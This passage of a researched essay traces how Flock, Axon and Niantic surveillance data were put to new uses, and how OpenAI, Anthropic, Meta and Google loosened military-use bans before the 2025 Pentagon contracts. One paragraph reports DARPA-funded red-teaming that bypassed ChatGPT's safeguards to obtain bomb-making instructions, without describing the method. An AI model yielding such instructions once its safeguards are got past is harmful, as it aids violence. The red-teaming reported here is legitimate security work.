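| By the end of 2026 | Every police search needs a case code, and every force must use a tool that flags unusual searches |

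Flock also stopped outside police forces from searching cameras in Illinois and Virginia, according to 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool*. This was probably the most effective of the early limits, because it did not depend on anyone being honest.

Flock required officers to type a reason for each search, and its software checked the reason for forbidden terms. Wyden's office learned that Flock accepted "investigation" as a reason. In a set of 11.4 million nationwide searches over six months, more than 14%, or about 1.6 million, gave only that word and no case number. A word filter could not have sorted these searches, and although most may have been proper, nobody can tell from the log. Marlow (2026), in *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, adds that officers got through by typing "hehehe", and that the drop-down menu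 Flock tried next showed them which answers were acceptable.

The offence filters of 2026 have the same weakness if officers can still choose the label. Compulsory case codes should help, since an auditor can compare a code with a real file. But officers can also find cars without running a search, because Flock's cameras can check each passing plate against "hotlists" of vehicles that police want to find. A filter on typed reasons cannot stop these alerts, since nobody types a reason for them. One widely used list targets immigrants on behalf of ICE, according to EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026).

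The shorter retention period is also more limited than it sounds. ABC11's *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (2026) reported a cut in the standard period from 30 days to seven, but existing customers would keep their current periods unless they chose otherwise, according to the company (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*).

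Individual contracts can differ much more than that. Gioino reports that in 2026 the inspector general of the Los Angeles police audited the force's agreements with Flock. Under one, Flock would keep all the data for five years. Another let it use material for "any purpose in Flock's sole discretion", and a third let it train machine-learning systems on anonymised footage. Flock's standard defence is that its customers own the data and decide who sees it. Even if customers do own the data, they can sign away much of their control over it.

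### Axon

Axon, the leading maker of police body cameras, already sold to police, so the change here was in the product's function. In June 2019 the company's independent ethics board concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough for body cameras. It was particularly worried about unequal performance across races and genders. The board asked Axon not to pursue face-matching products, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras* reported that the board also said it would not endorse any system that users could customise completely.

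On 2 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of Axon body cameras with face recognition, to be worn by about 50 officers (*Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). According to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025), the camera photographs people within roughly four feet of the officer and sends the images to a cloud service, which compares them with a police watch list. Police and Axon said that the system deletes images that don't match. According to Police1, the watch list held 6,341 people whom police had flagged, and a separate list held 724 people wanted on serious warrants. Officers would not learn of matches during the trial. Staff would check the results for accuracy later at the station.

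Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, published a defence the same day, *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025). He described the 2019 decision as a pause, taken because the technology "was not ready for responsible use". He also said that Edmonton was early field research, not a product launch.

This argument has some merit. The board had objected to the technology's reliability at the time, and a company told "not yet" may reasonably ask again six years later. It is also hard to establish in a laboratory whether face recognition works on a dark winter street in Edmonton. But in 2019 the Policing Project announced a firmer commitment, saying that Axon had agreed to "keep face recognition technology from its products". The people who walk past the cameras are also taking part in the research without having agreed to it. A former chair of the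 ethics board raised concerns about the pilot in an Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado.

The public learned of the new position and the trial at the same time, so no one could argue about the position before the trial began.

### Niantic

Niantic released Pokémon Go in 2016 as a phone game in which players walk to real places to catch imaginary creatures. It later invited players to film landmarks. In November 2024 the company said it was using these scans to build a "Large Geospatial Model", an AI system that learns what places look like in three dimensions. After some public alarm, Niantic said that scanning was optional and that playing the game did not by itself train the model. In 2025 it sold its main games business to Scopely and moved its mapping work into a separate company, Niantic Spatial.

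The scans helped to build a visual positioning system. A phone, robot or headset takes a picture of its surroundings, and software matches the picture to a stored three-dimensional map to calculate where the camera is and which way it is pointing. In a game, this lets a creature appear to stand on a particular bench. The same calculation can locate a soldier or a drone when an enemy has jammed GPS signals.

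Niantic Spatial now sells it for that purpose. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Vantor, a satellite-imagery company, to provide positioning "in GPS-denied environments", with field tests planned for early 2026. Niantic Spatial locates people and machines on the ground, and Vantor's software does the same for aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *Niantic Spatial, Vantor Offering Air And Ground Navigation Solution In GPS-Denied Areas*. If both use the same coordinates, a drone can report the position of something it sees to troops who have no GPS. The company's page for defence and intelligence customers, *Spatial solutions for mission-critical operations*, also offers the model for "autonomous systems and human-machine teaming".

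Niantic Spatial says the work is needed because jamming and false signals are now common and affect civilian robots too. That doesn't really address the objection of a player who scanned a fountain for a game and would not have scanned it for an army.

A sales page and a plan for field tests show that Niantic Spatial has widened its product's intended use to include defence, but not that any soldier has relied on it. How much the players contributed is also uncertain. Niantic Spatial says its system draws on data "collected from the ground, air, and space", and few people play Pokémon Go in a war zone, so a position fix there might depend little on players' scans of that place. The players' scans would still have helped to train the general method.

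### Why installed sensors make drift easy

Putting sensors where people are is the expensive part of a surveillance system. Once households, associations and cities have paid for that, adding a use is cheap. Flock needed an agreement between police forces, and Ring needed a link to Axon's evidence system. Search Party and the Edmonton trial needed software to search the images for something new. Niantic already had the players' scans, so it no longer needed their phones.

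Companies advertise that existing equipment can be put to police use. Axon sells a device that turns existing streetlights into detection tools "without the need for new infrastructure", as Police1 reported, and it certifies other makers' cameras to join its network.

Low cost also removes the occasions when people usually decide. A city council votes when it buys cameras, and a homeowner thinks about privacy, if at all, when installing one at the door. TALON was free, so a council had no new purchase to approve, and Search Party was on by default. Most people could miss the change even though neither company hid it, which is close to what Koops meant by an imperceptible transformation.

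The same mechanism lets a company reverse a change quickly. Flock, for example, could remotely close Illinois's cameras to outside police forces. Data that has already been copied or used for training is harder to recall. A police force that has copied another city's records may keep them after that city's retention period ends, and deleting a game does not remove a player's old scan from a trained model.

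### Solved crimes and consent for another purpose

The benefits can be substantial. After a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, Providence police had a description of a grey Nissan with Florida plates. They searched more than 70 Flock cameras, found that the car had passed 14 times since the start of the month, and got its plate number. Gioino reports that they traced the suspect to a storage unit in New Hampshire in less than a week. Ring says that seven neighbours also answered a Community Request with 168 videos, and that one video identified a witness who helped police find the car.

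The two accounts are consistent, and both tools seem to have been useful. But the case supports some uses much better than others. The Ring owners knew what the police were investigating and chose to help, so they consented to that specific use. The plate search began with cameras in the city where the crime took place. Wider sharing has also had successes. Flock credits TALON with helping police in Alabama arrest a man who had shot a deputy 170 miles away in Georgia. None of this is much evidence about the value of immigration searches by a wildlife agency.

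Flock's overall figures are harder to use. Langley claims that the technology assists in more than a million solved crimes a year, and that in July 2026 it detected over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars. "Assists" could mean anything from the Brown case to a lookup that confirmed what a detective already knew. A count of successes also doesn't show how many crimes would have gone unsolved without the cameras. Estimating that would require comparing similar places with and without them.

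Some people affected by these products also had more chance to consent than others. A Ring owner can refuse a request for footage, and a Pokémon Go player could decline to scan, though neither could easily have foreseen every later use. Drivers, visitors and pedestrians had no such choice, except indirectly through their elected council. A council that approved cameras for local burglaries has not obviously approved searches by police forces a thousand miles away.

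Many councils have since reconsidered. Gioino cites a count of 82 terminated Flock contracts between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the last five months of that period. Langley replied that Flock was gaining customers ten times as fast as it was losing them.

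## The first chatbot usage policies and the end of OpenAI's military ban, 2022 to January 2024

Ring and Flock expected police interest in their cameras from early on. OpenAI, by contrast, had a written ban on military use of its models in 2023, when ChatGPT was becoming popular, and kept it until 10 January 2024. Some military work with the models began before the ban ended.

### From approving applications to publishing rules

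Before it had a chatbot, OpenAI sold access to its language models, the text-generating systems that later powered ChatGPT. Developers built the models into their own programs, and OpenAI decided which programs to allow. The changelog on OpenAI's policy page starts in February 2021, when the company ruled against generators of tweets and Instagram posts. Later that year, it added case-by-case requirements and revised its list of uses it would almost always approve.

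OpenAI gave up much of this control shortly before it released ChatGPT in late November 2022. In October it stopped making developers wait for approval, and on 9 November it stopped asking them to register their applications, so a customer with a military project no longer had to tell OpenAI about it in advance. Instead, OpenAI would look for violations using "a combination of automated and manual methods".

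In February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules into a single usage policy. Its list of disallowed uses included malware, political campaigning, "high risk government decision-making" and "activity that has high risk of physical harm". The last category covered "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI said it might ask customers who broke the rules to make changes, and might close their accounts for repeated or serious violations.

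OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce its ban on military use against a military customer. In March 2023 an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the armed forces and spy agencies, told a conference that "we're all looking at ChatGPT". According to The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), a reporter asked OpenAI how it would enforce its policy in this case. A spokesperson replied with a link to the policy and declined to comment further.

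### What 30 developers forbade

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) is the broadest survey of these early rules. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, and most of the models in the survey generate text. Klyman collected the binding restrictions of 30 developers from their separate policies, terms of service and model licences. He read each document line by line and listed 127 banned uses, then went through every document again to mark which of these it explicitly mentioned. He counted a ban only if its wording was nearly identical to that of the listed use.

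Few of the policies covered weapons or surveillance. Of the 30 developers, 26 explicitly banned misinformation and 26 banned harassment, but only seven banned weapons-related content: Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Stability AI and the research institute AI2. Seven developers banned surveillance, but their bans differed in scope. AI2 singled out "military surveillance", while Google banned tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Klyman suggests that AI2's wording could shut out defence and intelligence contractors and that Google's could shut out spyware companies.

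Google is not among the seven developers that banned weapons content, but its 2018 AI Principles excluded weapons at the time. The principles limited what Google itself would build, whereas a usage policy limits what customers do.

Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the 127 bans and OpenAI's contained 46, while the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six. These totals are a poor measure of strictness, because a policy written in more detail gets a higher count. All 30 developers banned illegal content, which counts as one rule but covers a great deal. Deleting a ban on military use would lower a developer's total in Klyman's count by about one, the same as deleting a ban on plagiarism.

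Klyman last updated the list of policies in April 2024, three months after OpenAI dropped its military ban. The survey therefore covers the rules after that change, and we can't use it to determine how many developers had banned military use in 2023.

Klyman also measured how often pairs of developers agreed, counting a category as agreement if both banned it or neither did. Amazon's cloud service sold models from Anthropic and six other developers, including Amazon itself. Anthropic agreed with each of the six on less than 60% of the categories, which is low given that most developers leave out most categories and so agree by default. To respect every developer's rules, a reseller would have had to enforce several quite different policies or apply the strictest version of each rule to every model. Klyman found little evidence that resellers filtered requests to enforce the developers' rules.

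Little was known about how developers enforced their policies either. Klyman cites transparency reports from 14 developers. Ten gave some general details of enforcement, and eight disclosed whether users could appeal. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Some users had very likely broken the rules, so Google probably was not enforcing them much.

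### The new wording of 10 January 2024

OpenAI rewrote its entire usage policy page in January 2024. The table compares the parts that mattered most to a military customer, using quotations from The Intercept and OpenAI's earlier list.

| Subject | Before 10 January 2024 | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
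| Weapons | No "weapons development" | Do not "develop or use weapons" |
| Armed forces | No "military and warfare" | No mention |
| Computer security | No "generation of malware" | No unauthorised activities that violate the security of a service or system |

The general rule changed from prohibiting risky activities to prohibiting harm by users, so enforcing it meant linking the model's output to an injury. That link is hard to show when a model summarises reports in a headquarters, even if an officer later orders an attack based on a summary.

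The wording of the weapons clause became stricter, because it now covered using weapons as well as developing them. This probably changed little for armies, since the words "military and warfare" had already covered most of what they do with weapons.

The largest change was the deletion of "military and warfare", which OpenAI had listed as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. Read strictly, the old policy banned all military work, but it could also be read as banning only dangerous military work. Under that looser reading, an army could have used ChatGPT for administrative tasks such as payroll.

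OpenAI seems to have held both views. On 16 January The Washington Times (2024) published the company's statement that the old policy had been unclear about defence cybersecurity work. NBC San Diego reported that Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, said in an interview the same day that the company had previously had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military". She added that many people had thought this would rule out uses they considered in line with OpenAI's aims. Customers could reasonably have read the rule as a blanket ban, since a vice-president of the company described it as essentially that.

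### Two explanations for the change

OpenAI first said it had rewritten the policy to make it easier to read. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply". Ordinary users could now build GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT, and would need to understand the rules. Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

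In a later email, which The Intercept added to its article on 16 January, Felix gave a second reason, that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Felix said the update was meant to provide clarity and "the ability to have these discussions".

The second explanation for the deletion is more convincing. A three-word ban is easy to read, and OpenAI could have kept it in a shorter policy. A company that wanted to work with the Pentagon had a reason to remove it.

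Much of the rewrite did deal with custom GPTs, however, so the first explanation was not simply a pretext. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes the new page as three lists: universal rules, rules for developers and GPT builders, and conditions for marketing in OpenAI's GPT Store. The changelog's phrase "service-specific guidance" is therefore accurate but incomplete. Bai was writing for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. He said that the universal rules "integrated the preexisting restrictions", but did not mention that the military ban had gone. The deletion was easy to miss among so many other changes, even for someone trying to describe them.

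The Intercept instead singled out the deletion and asked specialists what it meant. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, thought the new wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it was not directly involved in developing weapons. She considered it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems that direct it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, said the policy's emphasis had moved from safety to legality, and that developing weapons and waging war are often lawful.

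Suchman's point is a stronger objection to the new text than Khlaaf's. OpenAI still banned developing and using weapons, lawful or not, so Khlaaf's description fits the treatment of military work better than the policy as a whole. But the new wording left unclear how closely a permitted use could be connected to a weapon. Google had left much the same gap in 2018, when it ruled out technology that "directly" facilitates injury.

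OpenAI told reporters that its policy also forbade using its tools for "communications surveillance". This did not ban all intelligence work, since analysts also use satellite images and published documents.

### DARPA's use of OpenAI's models

By then, OpenAI had been working publicly with DARPA for five months. On 9 August 2023, DARPA (2023) announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that automatically find and fix software flaws. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would offer competitors their technology and expertise. The prizes came to almost $20 million, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America’s Critical Software* (2023).

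This was a mild form of military work. The sponsor was part of the Defense Department, but the competitors' task was to protect software that runs infrastructure such as power grids and transport, much of it written by volunteers. That task does not appear to carry a high risk of physical harm, so the old policy allowed it on the lenient reading, though on the strict reading OpenAI was ignoring its own ban. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) later listed the project as part of the company's "existing work with the Pentagon".

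It is less clear when the teams first used OpenAI's models than when the announcement was made. The organisers planned the first qualifying event for spring 2024, so the teams may have done little with the models before the policy changed. However, OpenAI told Engadget in January 2024 that it was "already working with DARPA" (*OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*).

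DARPA had also paid for research that attacked ChatGPT. In October 2023 Alvaro Velasquez, a programme manager there, said that researchers he funded had completely bypassed language models' safeguards and got ChatGPT to explain how to make a bomb. The Washington Times asked OpenAI whether DARPA had broken its rules, and the company replied with its general statement about clarity. This was military-funded testing of the product, but its purpose was to find weaknesses, so it is poor evidence that soldiers were using ChatGPT in their work.

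Military staff also seemed to be using custom GPTs for paperwork. That would be better evidence, because those users would have been under OpenAI's own terms, but The Intercept reported it only in the days after the policy rewrite and did not say when anyone had started using them.

### The route through Microsoft

The clearest evidence of earlier military interest in using the models involves the Azure service through which Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, resold them. On 7 June 2023, Microsoft opened it to customers of Azure Government, its cloud for American public bodies. Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* suggested using the models to summarise field reports and write code.

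The Defense Department was already an Azure Government customer. An official at its Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, confirmed that the centre would experiment with OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023). OpenAI did not end its ban on military use until seven months later.

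In *Delivering Cutting-Edge AI Solutions to US Government* (2023), published at the end of October, Microsoft said that many agencies could already use OpenAI's models for unclassified work. It expected to offer them to selected national security customers in its classified clouds in the summer of 2024. Microsoft published this timetable ten weeks before OpenAI removed its ban.

In March 2026 Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with the Azure service in 2023. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarised the report and called the arrangement an apparent workaround. Microsoft confirmed that the service was available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's terms, but did not confirm when the Pentagon first got access.

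"Workaround" suggests that someone set out to evade the ban, which these accounts do not establish. The arrangement was public within days of the launch in June 2023, when VICE published *The Defense Department Now Has GPT-4, Thanks to Microsoft*. OpenAI almost certainly knew that its main partner was offering its models to the Defense Department.

### How a reseller's terms displace the maker's

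A usage policy binds the people who agree to it. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) are an agreement between OpenAI and its customer that includes the usage policies. A military office that bought the models through Azure signed Microsoft's terms instead, as Microsoft pointed out when its DALL-E pitch became public.

Microsoft's rules for the service did not exclude armed forces. The July 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* prohibits activities that significantly harm people or society but does not mention the military or weapons. It bans continuous surveillance of a person without valid consent and requires human oversight of decisions that could lead to physical injury. GigaLaw's *Microsoft Bans Police Departments' Use of AI for Facial Recognition* reports that Microsoft added to the terms in May 2024, so the 2023 wording may have differed somewhat.

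In some ways Microsoft was stricter than OpenAI. It required customers to register, describe their intended use and keep to it. OpenAI had dropped registration for its own customers in November 2022, so Microsoft probably knew more about what its military customers intended than OpenAI did about its own.

OpenAI also could not see what Azure customers were doing. Microsoft ran the models on its own machines and promised in *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* that prompts and answers were "NOT available to OpenAI". Microsoft might have had no record either. It recommended that government customers apply to change the content filters and data logging, and if it approved the logging request, it stored none of their prompts or answers. The aim was to protect sensitive government data, but as a result neither company could review an agency's past prompts to check how it had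 used the model.

OpenAI may have required Microsoft to impose the ban on Azure customers. Klyman notes that contracts between makers and resellers often contain use restrictions, but that outsiders can't tell how far these differ from the published policy. If OpenAI did require it, Microsoft either broke the contract or had an exemption, so the simpler explanation is that OpenAI never did.

### Which came first

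The evidence suggests that use came before the policy change, at least for the work OpenAI wanted to defend. The company was collaborating with DARPA by August 2023. It changed its policy in January 2024, removing doubt about whether the work was allowed, and then gave the collaboration as a reason for the change.

The Pentagon also appears to have used OpenAI's models through Microsoft before OpenAI lifted its military ban. By Microsoft's account of which terms applied, this use was not misuse and could have continued even if OpenAI had kept the ban. It still departed from the purpose OpenAI had stated for its models.

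OpenAI seems to have changed its rule before it sold directly to the military. Its own contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, came in June 2025, about 17 months after the rewrite. The ban may therefore have kept OpenAI from selling to the armed forces itself while Microsoft did so. But OpenAI may also have had nothing the Pentagon wanted to buy directly in 2023, in which case the ban made little difference.

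Nobody outside the companies knows how much the Pentagon used the models in 2023, or for what. The Defense Technical Information Center announced an experiment, but the news reports do not describe its results. OpenAI has not said whether it ever warned or suspended a military user under the old policy, or whether officials asked it to change that policy.

Contract records may not answer these questions, because they name the main contractor and can leave out the firm whose model it supplies. Fortune made this point in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024), after it did not find OpenAI among the named contractors. Two months earlier, in August 2024, Microsoft and the defence software company Palantir had agreed to offer AI services, including GPT-4, to American defence and intelligence agencies for classified work.

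## Government exceptions, withdrawn pledges and Pentagon contracts, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI opened its models to the armed forces by deleting three words from its published usage policy. Over the following year, its main American competitors did much the same in other ways. Anthropic kept its general rules but wrote exceptions for chosen agencies. Meta kept its military ban but exempted the United States and four allies. Google withdrew a pledge it had made more than six years earlier. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each worth up to $200 million.

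### Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had one of the most detailed policies in Klyman's survey. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, prohibited customers from designing or producing weapons and from tracking people without their consent, including for "battlefield management applications". Police could use Claude for little beyond office work and the search for missing people. But the policy let Anthropic adapt the restrictions by contract to the mission and legal powers of "certain governmental customers", if it judged the remaining safeguards adequate.

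Later that month Anthropic described its first exceptions in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Selected agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", for example to fight human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warn of military activity early enough for diplomats to act. They still could not use it for disinformation campaigns, censorship, "malicious cyber operations" or the design or use of weapons. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade in Anthropic's scheme for matching safeguards to a model's dangers. Anthropic also announced that two of its models were on sale in an Amazon marketplace for American intelligence agencies.

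This was more open than a private contract would have been, because anyone could learn that some agencies had looser terms. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* also lists what the company considers when it chooses an agency:

- how well the model suits the task
- the agency's legal powers
- its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- the degree of independent and democratic oversight

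However, the list does not name any agencies, and the page poorly reflected the terms they got. In December 2025, it still gave foreign intelligence analysis as its only example and stated that all other restrictions remained, including those on domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations.

The Pentagon's terms were looser than those on Anthropic's public page. They became known through a lawsuit that Anthropic brought against the government in 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The public page mentioned only intelligence analysis. Anthropic could perhaps argue that the cyber operations fit the public terms because a lawful cyberattack is not "malicious". The order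 gives no date for the wider terms, so the Pentagon could have obtained them at any time between 2024 and January 2026.

Two prohibitions applied to the Pentagon throughout, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without human oversight. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) claims that the general policy "has always prohibited" both "by its terms". The 2024 text doesn't name either one and covers them only through broader bans on violence, making weapons and tracking people without consent. Once Anthropic had relaxed some of its broad bans for the Pentagon, it had to state these two prohibitions explicitly.

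Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon followed its usage policy, and would probably have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. The court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Anthropic's Claude Gov models, built for national security customers, include a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

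The Pentagon began using Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner platforms in March 2025, about three months before Anthropic announced the models. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by then Anthropic expected agencies to use them for operational support and strategic planning as well as intelligence work.

A customer with a written exception may also need a different model, because the ordinary one may still refuse its requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to the court, Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this.

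### Meta and the Llama models

Meta's acceptable use policy for its open-weight Llama models barred their use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 1 November 2024, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used Llama anyway.

Six researchers from three institutions had described a tool called ChatBIT in a paper that June. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. The researchers built ChatBIT by adapting a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to process intelligence and give reliable information for operational decisions. They reported that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but did not explain how they measured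 this.

Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, doubted that so few records could achieve much. The paper is good evidence that military researchers broke Meta's rules, but it does little to show that Chinese soldiers were relying on Llama. Reuters also found a paper on using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare, and another on using Llama to support police decisions.

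Meta called any use by the Chinese army "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It could do little more than object, because people who download a model have no accounts for Meta to close and Meta does not see their prompts. The public knows about ChatBIT only because its makers published a paper. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also noted the difficulty of enforcement, since anyone can modify a released model for uses beyond its original purpose.

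On 4 November, three days after the Reuters story, Meta allowed American agencies and defence contractors to use Llama, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reported. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* described this as an exception to the acceptable use policy. A Meta spokesperson said Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand would also get access, so permission for military use now depended on the country.

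Meta had probably been preparing the change for some time, although the timing makes it look as if the Chinese research prompted it. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named 14 partner companies, which Meta is unlikely to have recruited over a weekend. The news report about the research may still have affected the date or tone of the announcement. According to Deccan Herald, it worsened Meta executives' existing fears of harsh regulation of open models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented Llama as an American asset in a race with China.

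Clegg's examples also suggest that some use came before the public exception. He wrote that Lockheed Martin, a weapons maker, "has incorporated" Llama into its AI development system, and that Oracle was already building a tool to help technicians repair military aircraft. Scale AI was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is much closer to combat. Meta may have given these companies private permission earlier, and some of them may have thought that tasks such as writing code fell outside the ban.

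The old ban had probably restrained American contractors more than the Chinese army, so the exception removed it for the customers who were most likely to obey. A company such as Lockheed Martin has lawyers and a reputation to protect, which gives it good reason to respect a licence even if Meta cannot see what it is doing. Meta had no comparable leverage over a military laboratory in Beijing.

Clegg wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for doing so ethically and in line with international law. He did not list any military uses that remained forbidden to these customers. Anthropic had entered the same market but kept some decisions about acceptable use for itself. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* noted that Meta and Anthropic both relied on government contractors to meet security and purchasing requirements.

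### OpenAI and Anduril

On 4 December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril Industries, an American weapons maker. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's "most significant push yet into the defense sector". The companies planned to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's hardware and software to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024).

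According to Quartz, OpenAI's models would quickly combine incoming data and reduce the work of the people operating the defences. The companies would also train the models on Anduril's records of drone threats and operations. Adapting the models to a military task went well beyond office paperwork and was a clear drift from OpenAI's 2023 policy, which had forbidden "military and warfare" uses.

It is less clear whether the project complied with the 2024 policy, under which customers still could not "develop or use weapons". A system that helps an operator shoot down a drone is part of a weapon in the ordinary sense of the word. The rule made no exception for defensive weapons, although OpenAI could reply that the aim is to protect soldiers. It could also reply that the target has no crew, but the press release reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*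 (2024) included "legacy manned platforms" among the threats that American forces face. OpenAI seems to have read its rule narrowly or made an exception for Anduril. In January, Lucy Suchman had warned that the new wording could separate a weapon from the systems that direct it, and the Anduril project came close to doing this within a year.

The announcement described a plan, so it does not establish that anyone used the combined system in the field.

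### Google's new principles

Google removed the list of "applications we will not pursue" from its *AI Principles* on 4 February 2025. The table compares the old and new versions.

| Subject | Before 4 February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them, or other technology mainly meant to injure people | No mention |
| Surveillance | Google will not pursue technology for surveillance that violates international norms | No mention, though Google undertakes to promote privacy |
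| International law and human rights | Google will not pursue technology whose purpose contravenes their accepted principles | Google will use "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback to align with them |
| Risks and benefits | Likely benefits must substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Nearly the same test |

Google's *AI Principles* had always included a test of risks and benefits alongside the list of excluded uses. The revision removed the list, and the test is the main part that remains. Google could previously reject a weapons project without considering how useful the weapon would be, but it now weighs each project and can accept a weapon if it judges the benefits large enough. Google had reserved the right to change the list, writing at the end of it that "this list may evolve".

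In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI research, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology on which countless organisations now build, and noted that the G7 and international standards bodies had published frameworks that companies could follow. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead", with companies and governments working together to support national security.

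Only the national security argument directly concerns the deleted list. The first two reasons explain why Google might revise its principles after seven years, but not why it dropped the exclusion of weapons. A company can exclude particular uses of a general-purpose technology, as most usage policies do.

Hassabis and Manyika presented the new text as three "core tenets" and did not mention that the exclusions were gone. OpenAI had been similarly quiet about its own change a year earlier, but reporters noticed Google's at once. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, compared the new page with an archived copy from 30 January that still had the list. A Google spokesperson declined to answer their specific questions about weapons and surveillance. The privacy group EPIC called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible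 AI Principles* (2025).

Google may not have needed to change its principles to sell a chatbot to the Pentagon. The principal purpose of a general language model is not to injure people, so the old exclusion would arguably have allowed the sale, much as it allowed Project Maven. Removing the list settled that question and also permitted more direct work on weapons.

### The Pentagon agreements of 2025

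OpenAI signed first, in an agreement the Pentagon announced in June 2025. An official said the next day that similar deals with other companies would follow, according to DefenseScoop. On 14 July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI alongside OpenAI's (CDAO, 2025).

All four were two-year agreements to build prototypes. They were "other transaction" agreements, which let the Pentagon buy experimental technology outside its standard purchasing rules. Each company could receive up to $200 million, but HigherGov, which compiles federal contract records, lists a potential award value of only $1,999,999 for OpenAI's agreement. The $200 million figure doesn't measure how much the Pentagon used the models.

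In its official announcement, CDAO said it wanted AI agents that could carry out a series of tasks, and that the technology would serve "our warfighting domain" as well as intelligence and business systems. In June the Pentagon had announced OpenAI's agreement in similar words.

OpenAI put more emphasis on office work. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times, it said the project would explore how AI could help the Pentagon "transform its administrative operations", and it presented its wider government programme as a way to reduce paperwork. Bowden (2025) reported in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* that Google offered chips for training AI models and Agentspace, a tool that lets AI agents search an organisation's applications. xAI launched a product range called "Grok for Government" on the day of the July announcement, according to Dawn's *US defence department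 awards contracts to Google, Musk's xAI*.

Anthropic described the work in more detail, saying it would build prototypes trained on Pentagon data, help defence experts anticipate hostile uses of AI, and exchange "technical insights, performance data, and operational feedback".

### What the companies agreed to do

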